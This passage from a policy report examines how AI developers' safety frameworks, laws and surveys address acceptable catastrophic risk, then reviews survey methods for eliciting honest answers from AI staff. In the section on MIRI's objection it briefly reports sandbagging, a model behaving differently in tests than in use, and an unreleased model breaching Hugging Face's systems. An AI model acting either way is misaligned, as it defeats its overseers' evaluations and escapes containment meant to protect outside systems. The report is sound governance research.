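The exceptions mostly concern competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. This last requirement sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful company in the industry.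 Google DeepMind introduced an allowance for marginal risk in version 3.0 without specifying a method for applying it. Meta builds the comparison into its trigger, since a model cannot "uniquely enable" an attack that existing tools already make possible.

These clauses weaken the frameworks, but they are also among the more honest passages in them. A developer's operative threshold probably depends on what its rivals do, for the reasons given in the previous section, and a policy that left this out would misrepresent how the developer makes decisions.

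The frameworks are less helpful on who would make the decision. OpenAI is fairly clear that its leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils, which would at least have given an interviewer somewhere to start asking about its threshold. It now refers to an "appropriate governance function" without identifying anyone.

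### How the frameworks score against other industries

A paper first circulated in December 2025 compares the frameworks more systematically. It covers the twelve companies that had published one under the Seoul summit commitments, which some companies joined later. Six other signatories had published none. The scores here are from a revised version, which mentions Anthropic's February 2026 policy but still assesses the one from May 2025.

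The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company's framework scores 0 on a criterion it does not mention and 100 per cent on one it addresses in an exemplary way. The researchers marked down optional wording such as "we may consider". Two of them did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency between companies.

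Risk thresholds belong to the analysis group. To do well in this group, a company must define the most risk it will accept and translate that limit into measurable warning signs and measurable standards for its safeguards. It must also show that meeting those standards would keep the remaining risk within the limit, and commit to pausing development if the safeguards fall short.

| | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance | Commitment to halt development |
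|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | under 10% | 25% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% | 50% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | under 10% | 25% or less |

OpenAI had the best score for risk analysis, at 28 per cent. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best passage in any framework for each criterion would score 54 per cent overall but only 39 per cent for risk analysis, the lowest result of the four groups of criteria.

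No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI received 10 per cent on that criterion because it put figures on severe harm, but the researchers could not tell what probability of such harm it would accept. Cohere and the chipmaker Nvidia, which are outside the leading group, come closer to this format. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and Nvidia scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but neither company uses the result to state a limit.

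No company documented how it had arrived at its risk tolerance. Almost all of them scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on it. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it mentions drawing on relevant research and on information shared in industry forums, though this falls short of asking the people exposed to the risk.

The scores rate what companies have written down, and the researchers acknowledge the consequences. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if it was far too high to catch a dangerous model, while a company with strict internal rules would score badly if its public document was brief. Rankings also depend on the evidence considered. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind overall, but AI Lab Watch, another assessment, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

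Some of the scores are debatable. xAI scored 50 per cent for its commitment to halt, the same as OpenAI, even though xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. The researchers' organisation had also helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The finding about probabilities is more reliable than the rankings, because checking whether a document contains a number takes little judgement.

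The paper also compares successive versions of two frameworks, and both had become less specific. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise that outside experts would test its safeguards. Google DeepMind loosened its definitions of dangerous capabilities in weapons, cyberattack and AI research. Neither company gave a clear justification. A company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal rules, but readers cannot tell when this has happened.

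### What governments have written

In the Seoul commitments, governments let companies set their own thresholds, which could be defined by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. The companies were to seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, which makes the near-zero scores for consultation harder to defend. They also plainly committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, but each company can later change the thresholds it set.

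The European Union sets out more of the procedure in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must explain how it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of risk, and must allow a safety margin. The company chooses the tiers and the margin, and it should go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

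OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices match the European code and Californian law. The framework has three tiers of capability for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top cyber tier uses almost the same words as the Critical level in the *Preparedness Framework*. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. The company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for all three dangers, but the document includes neither the estimates nor the highest probability it would accept.

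OpenAI has disclosed that it treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic acted on similar grounds in May 2025. OpenAI's practice doesn't show how much risk it would accept once it knew whether a model had crossed the threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a numerical threshold for the severity of a single incident: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Its definition of catastrophic risk addresses probability only with the words "foreseeable and material", and legislators put no figure on either.

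Suppose one developer puts the chance of such an incident in the coming year at 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in 20. Both would have to publish and follow a safety framework, but the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't bar the second developer from releasing its model. The British nuclear limit allows much less discretion because it sets an annual probability as well as a harm.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so publishing a false threshold would expose the developer to legal liability. But the penalty may also give lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the framework, because a developer can't be penalized for misstating a probability it never gave.

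OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm because of California law. Its governance framework takes its thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from that law, but omits the serious injuries that the law also counts. The *Preparedness Framework* sets its thresholds at thousands of people harmed and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so its financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. OpenAI says the two documents serve different purposes and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone who asks the company how much catastrophic risk it would accept therefore needs to specify which definition they mean.

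New York's RAISE Act now uses the same severity threshold as California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set a slightly different one (100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage) and forbade developers to release a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. "Unreasonable" at least addresses how much risk is acceptable, but it leaves a regulator or court to work out the level, probably after a dispute has begun.

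### Leaders' estimates of catastrophe

Some leaders have been more willing than their companies to give probabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly with AI. Elon Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with an estimate that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of ending humanity. Both men's companies have continued to build more capable models.

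Amodei's risk threshold could be lower than 25 per cent, even though he has not stopped at that figure. His estimate covers everything that might go badly, whichever company causes it, whereas Anthropic's decision depends on how much the risk would fall if Anthropic stopped. If he thought the chance would be 24.8 per cent without his company, carrying on would show only that he accepts 0.2 percentage points of added risk. If he thought it would be 26 per cent, because a less careful rival would take Anthropic's place, he could carry on and still refuse to add any risk.

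The estimates are also vague, because "really badly" could include outcomes far short of extinction and neither man gave a time period. To turn his estimate into a threshold, each would also have to say what the probability would be if his company stopped, and how large the difference between the two probabilities would have to be before he stopped it. No head of a major developer seems to have given that second figure in public.

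The closest written example may be a passage in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and to start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. (The charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. A company can evidently tie a major sacrifice to a probability when it wants to, though this probability is of another project's success, not of harm.

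### Whether a company could honestly give a number

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has a more basic objection, which is that the frameworks imply a confidence nobody is entitled to. A promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability is reassuring only if the developer notices in time and the safeguards work. On this view, a more precise threshold would not help much, because a model could still pass it without the developer knowing.

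OpenAI's documents lend this some support. OpenAI regards any single test of a model as a lower bound on what it can do, because better techniques may later draw more out of it. It also lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real conditions, among the problems that need more research. After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely solely on sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems) to contain highly capable models. In the twelve frameworks that the researchers scored, no company offered proof that its safeguards would be enough.

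OpenAI assumes a model has a dangerous capability when it can't rule that out, which partly answers MIRI. A developer that follows this rule can act without first proving that a model is dangerous. But the rule fails if a test wrongly rules the capability out, which could happen if the model sandbags.

Developers answer the demand for numbers by citing the same uncertainty. Google DeepMind sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk for its misalignment levels because it considers the levels exploratory. Meta hopes that publishing its approach will encourage work on "the quantification of risks and benefits". Cohere leaves the risk of self-replicating AI out of its framework, arguing that studies of how likely it is lack mature methods.

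The difficulty is real, and the scoring paper partly supports the developers on this. A company that copied the best passages in each area would score 75 per cent on governance and 39 per cent on risk analysis. The researchers suggest that AI companies have not adopted good governance practices that already exist in other industries, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

However, uncertainty doesn't fully excuse developers for not stating a limit. Poor risk estimates make a limit hard to apply, but a company can still decide what risk it would accept, just as a patient can decide to refuse any operation with more than a 1 in 100 chance of killing them before a surgeon has estimated the chance. Poor estimates also make the softer wording that companies use instead hard to apply. OpenAI undertakes to judge whether a model's risk is "acceptable" before deploying it, but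 it would have trouble doing so if it could not tell whether the risk was above or below 1 per cent. Companies also don't need better science to ask their governments or the public how much risk they would accept.

Competition may explain the missing numbers better than the difficulty of estimating risk does. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, noted in 2025 that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose rivals carried on with weaker safeguards. That worry would remain even if everyone could estimate the risk perfectly. The remedy is a conditional limit or a law that binds every developer, and either could be adopted before the science improves.

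## Surveys that ask about thresholds directly

Published policies do not state the probability of harm a developer would accept, so an obvious next step is to ask for it in a survey. Researchers can promise anonymity, put one carefully defined question to many people, and reach staff and officials who do not control what their organisation publishes. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) had most of these advantages in the first survey on AI thresholds, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, but they asked how thresholds ought to work, not what level of risk anyone would accept.

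### What experts want from thresholds

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take part, and 166 did. Most of the invitations went to a network of experts who advise the OECD on AI policy. The rest went to AI researchers, including some at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the averages for the five statements they agreed with most and the five they agreed with least:

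| Most agreement | Average | Least agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 | AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 | AI companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies should scrutinise a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 | There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
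| Thresholds should be updated periodically | 1.47 | There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 | Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |

The respondents did not trust developers to police themselves. They also agreed that companies may play down risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44). But they did not want governments to set thresholds alone either, and preferred panels that included academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

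Respondents were less sure that thresholds should be numerical. On that statement, 32 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, more than on any other, and the average score was only 0.62. The statement covered every kind of threshold, including amounts of computing power, so the answers don't show whether respondents would want a number for the probability of a catastrophe.

Respondents agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22). But they were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether poor risk estimates are a reason not to let a threshold automatically block a release. Someone can apparently consider a level of risk unacceptable without wanting it to automatically block a release. An interviewer who hears an executive call a 1 per cent risk unacceptable should therefore ask what the company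 would do at 2 per cent.

Support for pausing depended on the situation described in the statement. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether a developer pauses development averaged only 0.50, with 22 per cent neutral and the second-widest spread in the survey. The average rose to 0.83 when the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, and to 1.27 when a model had crossed a red line. The first statement's standard deviation was just under 1 on a scale four points wide, which is more consistent with people differing over how strongly to support a pause than with two opposed camps.

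Schuett and colleagues asked whether risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion, meaning surveys of how much risk a varied group of experts finds acceptable. Respondents were mildly in favour (0.63). Although the respondents were themselves such a group, the researchers did not ask them how much risk they found acceptable.

Private-sector respondents were less supportive of several of these ideas than other respondents. They were neutral (−0.08) on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, while the others were in favour (0.70). Schuett had recommended this approach in his earlier paper with Koessler and Anderljung. Private-sector respondents also agreed much less strongly that companies should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33). They leaned against using training compute to pick out models for scrutiny and against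 setting separate thresholds for models with published weights, both of which the others supported.

This is roughly what we would expect from commercial interest, but the private-sector group contained only about 25 people. Those who agreed to be named came from firms such as PwC and IBM as well as from Google and Microsoft, so they can't be taken to represent the leading developers. Across 98 statements, about five would show a statistically significant difference at the 95 per cent level by chance, even if the two groups held identical views.

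Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and some participants doubted that they are. Respondents may have understood the key terms differently, even though the survey defined them. Every question was optional, and the number answering fell from about 160 on the first group of statements to about 113 on the last, so the results on what companies should do after exceeding a threshold come from the more persistent respondents.

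A public consultation from July to October 2024 drew only 45 participants, including prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. More than half said that compute thresholds should complement other kinds of threshold. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds, though one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". None of the six open questions asked participants to name an acceptable level of risk.

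### Surveys that come closer to a number

The closest thing to a direct answer comes from a survey of 933 members of the Australian public, which Noetel (2026) helped to run and describes in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Half of them would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Noetel does not give a median threshold, but for that trade it must be close to 1 per cent, since half refused at that level. In the same survey, 80 per cent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

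These answers are strict by the standards of economic theory. Jones calculates that the acceptable risk of extinction is above 25 per cent in return for a doubled lifespan. Twenty years is a smaller gain, but a 1 per cent risk of death shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by only about five months on average. The Australians who refused may have been thinking of future generations, or doubted that the benefits would arrive. Some may have objected to anyone risking other people's lives at all.

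In the same survey, about 94 per cent of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which is a far stricter standard. Noetel gives the risk of death in commercial aviation as 1 in 30 million per flight, and a 1 per cent risk is 300,000 times higher. The first figure is for a single flight and the second is for a whole technology, but few people answering a questionnaire would stop to convert between them. To most respondents, "as safe as flying" probably meant "very safe", but Noetel's headline figure of 4,000 treats it as a number they had chosen.

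Surveys of AI experts mostly ask how large the risk is, not how much risk would be acceptable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, collected estimates of the probability and severity of harms from more than 270 experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came somewhat closer to asking about thresholds. The survey asked 111 AI experts when people should build artificial general intelligence, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it tended to disagree. Experts who want to go ahead may therefore think the risk is low, and their answers may reveal little about how much risk they would tolerate.

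One way round this is to ask each respondent for both a risk estimate and a policy preference. The public questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, and later whether AI progress should speed up, stay as it is, slow down or pause indefinitely. A researcher could match the two answers to see roughly how high people's estimates have to be before most of them want a pause. The result would be less reliable if some people want a pause for other reasons, such as worry about their jobs.

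Five AI developers completed a 34-question survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety. One question asks whether the company has a written policy of notifying outside authorities when a model exceeds the company's own "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if the company will never release the model. The answers ranged from no such policy to a duty to notify a regulator. The question assumes the company has a threshold and does not ask what it is.

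No published survey appears to have asked executives or staff at AI companies, or government officials, for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. Lack of access can't fully explain this, because Schuett and colleagues invited researchers from three leading developers, and about a quarter of the people who completed their survey worked in the public sector.

### How safe is safe enough

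Researchers in other fields have argued since the 1960s about whether asking people is the right method. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from behaviour instead. He compared the chance of death per hour in activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with the money people spent on or earned from them. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between the two by trial and error, and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times higher when they choose them than when others impose them. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial can be about eight times as dangerous.

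*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked 76 people in Oregon, all members of the League of Women Voters or their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power. Participants said how much safer each would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. Like Starr, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities and were stricter about risks they had not chosen. But the participants thought many existing risks were too high, and saw little connection between how dangerous an activity currently was and how much good it did.

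The two studies disagreed because Starr's method counts any risk people live with as one they accept. But people may live with a risk because they don't know about it, have no alternative or lack the power to reduce it. Surveys avoid this mistake but introduce another, because respondents can demand more safety without giving anything up for it.

For AI, the better method depends on whose threshold is being measured. Members of the public live with the current level of AI risk, but this is poor evidence that they accept it because they did not choose it. A developer chooses whether to train its next model, so its actions are good evidence of its operative threshold, provided we also know how much risk it believed it was taking. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues were neutral (−0.02) on basing AI risk thresholds on the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such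 as driving.

Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks also matters for surveys of a company's staff. If it holds for AI, an engineer might accept a risk from a project she chose to join but find the same risk outrageous if a company in another country imposed it on her. A questioner should specify whether respondents are to imagine choosing the risk or having it imposed on them.

### Saying and paying

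People often sacrifice less in a real choice than they say they would in a hypothetical one. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias and measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. *A meta-analysis of hypothetical bias in stated preference valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.35. At that ratio, people who say they would pay $27 pay $20. Some studies found much larger gaps, and an earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001) put the average ratio at about three.

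If AI developers behave the same way, they overstate their willingness to halt, and the thresholds they act on are higher than the ones they state. But the ratio does not justify correcting a stated threshold of 1 per cent to 1.35 per cent, because it describes amounts of money, and these studies do not show how it would apply to probabilities.

The sacrifices also differ greatly. Participants in these experiments usually spend modest sums of their own money, and nobody else's decision affects what they get for it. A company that halted could lose billions of dollars and its lead over its rivals, and much of the loss would fall on investors and staff who did not answer the question. Economists can calculate a ratio because they can run the real version of the choice with hundreds of people, whereas very few companies have had to decide whether to halt a major training run. A developer that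 expects its answer to become law also has reason to err in the other direction.

The research on payments is therefore a reason to doubt a low stated threshold, particularly from someone who gains by sounding cautious, but it doesn't show how far to adjust the number. The same doubt applies to the Australians who supported a ten-year delay, since they gave up nothing by agreeing to it in a survey.

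### How wording moves the answers

The best evidence on wording comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that asks AI researchers about the future of their field. These surveys are about the size of the risk and not about how much of it is acceptable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. It put three versions of a question about human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

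- the probability that future AI advances would cause it
- the probability that they would do so within the next 100 years
- the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it

The average answer ranged from 14 to 19.4 per cent depending on the wording, according to the campaign group PauseAI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4 per cent for the version with the time limit. The version about control had the highest average, which is illogical because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The 2022 survey showed the same reversal, with medians of 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for AI advances in general.

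A different group of people answered each version, and many probably chose round numbers. When answers bunch at 5 and 10 per cent, a small difference between two groups can double the median. Naming a specific cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine. Either way, a researcher who used only one version could have reported a figure twice or half as high without doing anything wrong.

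Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. YouGov noted that, of two polls on whether AI might end humanity, one asked about a pause in AI research before the extinction question and the other asked after it. Someone who has just endorsed a pause may feel obliged to name a risk high enough to justify it. One of the polls also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, which can lead people to compare dangers instead of judging one in isolation.

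The answer format can affect a survey's results more than the question does. One polling team offered a choice of phrases and estimated that 66 per cent of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In a later survey it asked for a percentage, and the median answer was 15 per cent. Other differences between the two surveys may explain part of that gap, but probably not many people who mean 15 per cent would choose "not at all likely".

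A threshold survey would also need a response format that can record very small risks. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* uses a slider that starts at zero and moves in steps of 1 per cent. A respondent whose limit was 1 in 10,000, like that of the British nuclear regulators, would have to choose between zero and a figure a hundred times too high. Odds such as "1 in 100" and "1 in 10,000" would work better, because respondents could enter very small risks as easily as large ones.

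Nobody appears to have tested whether wording changes AI thresholds in the same way, but a survey could easily do so. It could ask half the respondents at what risk they would stop, and the other half what risk they would accept for a stated benefit. If the two medians differed by a factor of ten, that would suggest many respondents had no settled threshold and were making one up as they answered. Choice-based questions, in which people pick between concrete options, avoid some of this problem.

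### Who does not answer

About 20,000 researchers were invited to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and roughly one in seven did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who believe in AI doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics also declined, the average estimates are too high. Field's response rate was even lower, at 10 per cent of the 1,090 people he emailed, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme.

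A low response rate can make a survey's results very inaccurate. Suppose that 10 per cent of AI company staff answer a survey and 60 per cent of those say their employer should halt at a 1 per cent risk. The true share among all staff could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of those who didn't answer agree, to 96 per cent, if all of them do.

An executive could ignore a survey about thresholds to conceal their own, or because their lawyers worry about California's ban on misleading statements. Other people would decline because they think the question is silly or have never formed a view. Techniques that hide individual answers might persuade the first two groups to reply, but would do little to persuade the others.

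The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire had the five highest overall scores of the nine in its index. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer and took the bottom four places, although Alibaba Cloud missed fifth place by only a hundredth of a point. This is partly because the institute gives credit for answering and uses the answers as evidence for its grades. Still, the companies that outsiders know least about would probably also be the least likely to answer a survey about thresholds. With only nine companies, no statistical adjustment could make up for four missing answers. The gaps would also make the other five answers harder to interpret, because each company's threshold depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

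## Questioning techniques that shield the respondent

When an AI company ignores a questionnaire, a researcher can still survey its employees. Suppose the survey asks whether they agree with this statement: "My employer would release a model it believed exceeded its own risk limit." An engineer who agrees may tick "disagree" if she thinks her manager could find out. This is sensitivity bias, the error that occurs when people change their answers because the truth would embarrass or harm them. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have tried to reduce it with indirect questions, which let them estimate how many people in a group agree without learning what any one of them thinks.

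Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that sensitivity bias arises only when the respondent has some person or organisation in mind, thinks it could learn or infer the answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects harm from giving a different one. All four conditions could easily hold at an AI company. An engineer filling in a survey on a work laptop may be thinking of her employer, which might trace her answers, would obviously prefer some answers to others, and could dismiss her.

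Most indirect questions address only one of these conditions, the fear that someone could work out the respondent's answer. That may not be enough, because an honest answer can also harm other people. An engineer who owns shares in the company might deny the statement to protect its reputation, even if she were certain nobody could trace her answer.

### Hiding an answer behind chance

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed giving each respondent a spinner. In a version for AI staff, the spinner lands on "I agree" 70 per cent of the time and "I disagree" 30 per cent. An engineer spins it where the interviewer can't see, and says "yes" if it lands on her real view and "no" if it doesn't. A "yes" could therefore come from someone who agrees or someone who disagrees.

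The interviewer can't interpret a single answer, but can work backwards from the total. If p is the chance that the spinner lands on "I agree", then

estimated share who agree = (share who say "yes" − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 84 of 200 staff (42 per cent) say "yes", the estimate is (0.42 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 30 per cent.

The choice of p determines how much privacy respondents get. If 30 per cent of staff really agree, an engineer's "yes" at p = 0.7 raises the chance that she agrees from 30 to 50 per cent. At p = 0.9 the chance rises to 79 per cent, which she might find uncomfortable. At p = 0.5 the answers contain no information about whether staff agree.

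Many later researchers have used a coin instead. The engineer says "yes" if the coin lands heads or she agrees with the statement, and otherwise says "no". About half the staff will say "yes" because of the coin, so the researcher doubles the share who say "yes" and subtracts 100 per cent. If 65 per cent say "yes", the estimate is again 30 per cent. The weakness of this version is that "no" is completely safe, since only someone who disagrees should say it. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) notes that some distrustful respondents say "no" whatever the instructions.

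The crosswise model has no safe answer and needs no coin. The researcher asks the engineer two yes-or-no questions at once, such as whether she agrees with the statement and whether her mother's birthday is in January or February. The engineer reveals only whether her two answers are the same. About one person in six has a mother born in those months, so if nobody agreed with the statement, five in six would report "same". If everyone agreed, one in six would. A result of 63 per cent reporting "same" corresponds to 30 per cent agreeing. The calculation is the same as Warner's, with the birthday replacing the spinner.

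### Hiding an answer in a count

In a list experiment, the researcher divides the staff at random into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements:

- I have worked here for more than two years.
- I changed teams in the past year.
- I cycle to work.
- I published a paper in the past year.

The other half sees the same four plus the statement about releasing a model. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the researcher attributes the difference to the added statement and estimates that 30 per cent agree with it.

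A respondent who reports five out of five or zero reveals her answer to the added statement, though one who reports zero is unlikely to mind. The researcher can make these extreme counts rarer by choosing statements that seldom go together. The calculation also assumes that the added statement does not change how people respond to the other four, which may not hold if a startling claim about their employer makes them more guarded about every statement.

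List experiments are easy to answer but imprecise. Blair and colleagues reproduce an example from Kenya, where a researcher used one list after the 2007 election to estimate how many voters had received money from a party or politician, and another to estimate how many had voted for someone because of such money. Subtracting the averages gives about 20 per cent for the first and 24 per cent for the second. The second share cannot really be larger than the first, but each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

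### Asking about colleagues and rewarding honesty

A simpler approach is to ask the engineer what her colleagues think. Fisher (1993), who studied this kind of question in consumer research, attributed biased answers to a wish to avoid embarrassment and make a good impression. People have less reason to protect other people's image than their own, so they may be more candid about what "most people here" believe.

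This should help less with the statement about releasing a model, because that statement is already about someone other than the respondent. The engineer is probably more worried about disloyalty than embarrassment, and saying "most of my colleagues think the company would break its own limit" is hardly more loyal than saying she thinks so herself. She also may not know what her colleagues think.

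A respondent's guesses about her colleagues can still be useful if the researcher also asks her what share of those who agree with a statement would admit it. Suppose 12 per cent of staff say they agree, and staff guess on average that only 40 per cent of those who agree would say so. Dividing 12 by 0.4 gives an estimate of 30 per cent. This works only if staff are good at judging their colleagues' candour.

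Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, used predictions about other people in a different way, to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each respondent gives their own answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k then scores

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ is the share of people who gave a particular answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is the respondent's own prediction. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions, and the researcher sets its weight, α.

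Suppose staff predict that 20 per cent will agree with the statement and 30 per cent do. "Agree" then earns log(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41, and "disagree" earns log(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13. The engineer doesn't know these figures in advance, but she has a reason to expect honesty to pay. Her own view is some evidence of what other people think. If she agrees, she will probably expect agreement to be more common than her colleagues who disagree expect it to be, and so more common than the group as a whole predicts. Someone who disagrees can reason in the same way about "disagree". Honesty therefore gives the best expected score even to someone who believes they are in a minority. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. (Reciprocal scoring, a forecasting method that a later section describes, also rewards people for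 predicting others' answers.)

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports a test in which the researchers knew the truth. They asked people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more honest.

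The most relevant trial involved professionals with reputations to protect. Researchers emailed 5,964 psychologists at American universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in any of ten questionable research practices, from leaving out inconvenient results to inventing data. About 36 per cent responded. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay people individually and instead promised a donation to charity for each respondent. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, as judged by Prelec's scoring, while the control group heard only that there would be a donation.

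| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, donation depended on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Left some measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Claimed to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopped collecting data early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive tended to have more effect on practices that psychologists found harder to defend, as we would expect if it overcame a reluctance to confess. But only the increases in the second and third rows were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten practices. The pattern also weakened when they excluded the practice of falsifying data, which very few people admitted to.

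The psychologists also estimated how many of their peers had engaged in each practice and how many of those would admit it. For falsifying data, the researchers averaged three estimates: the share of people who admitted it, the share of peers they thought had done it, and the admitted share adjusted for how many they thought would admit it. The average was 9 per cent, five times the rate that people admitted even with the incentive. Nobody knows which of the two rates is closer to the truth. A survey of AI staff could easily produce a similar gap between what people say about themselves and about their colleagues.

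Yes-or-no questions of any kind may miss some admissions, as a smaller experiment by the same researchers suggests. They asked 133 people at a conference about 25 questionable practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Apparently people who have done something once or twice often answer "no". Similarly, an engineer who thinks her employer would exceed its limit only if a rival was about to overtake it might disagree with an unqualified statement that it "would".

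### How well the techniques recover the truth

Nobody appears to have used any of these techniques with AI developers' staff or with government officials who deal with AI. The case for using them here relies on an analogy with surveys about abortion, drinking, vote buying and research misconduct.

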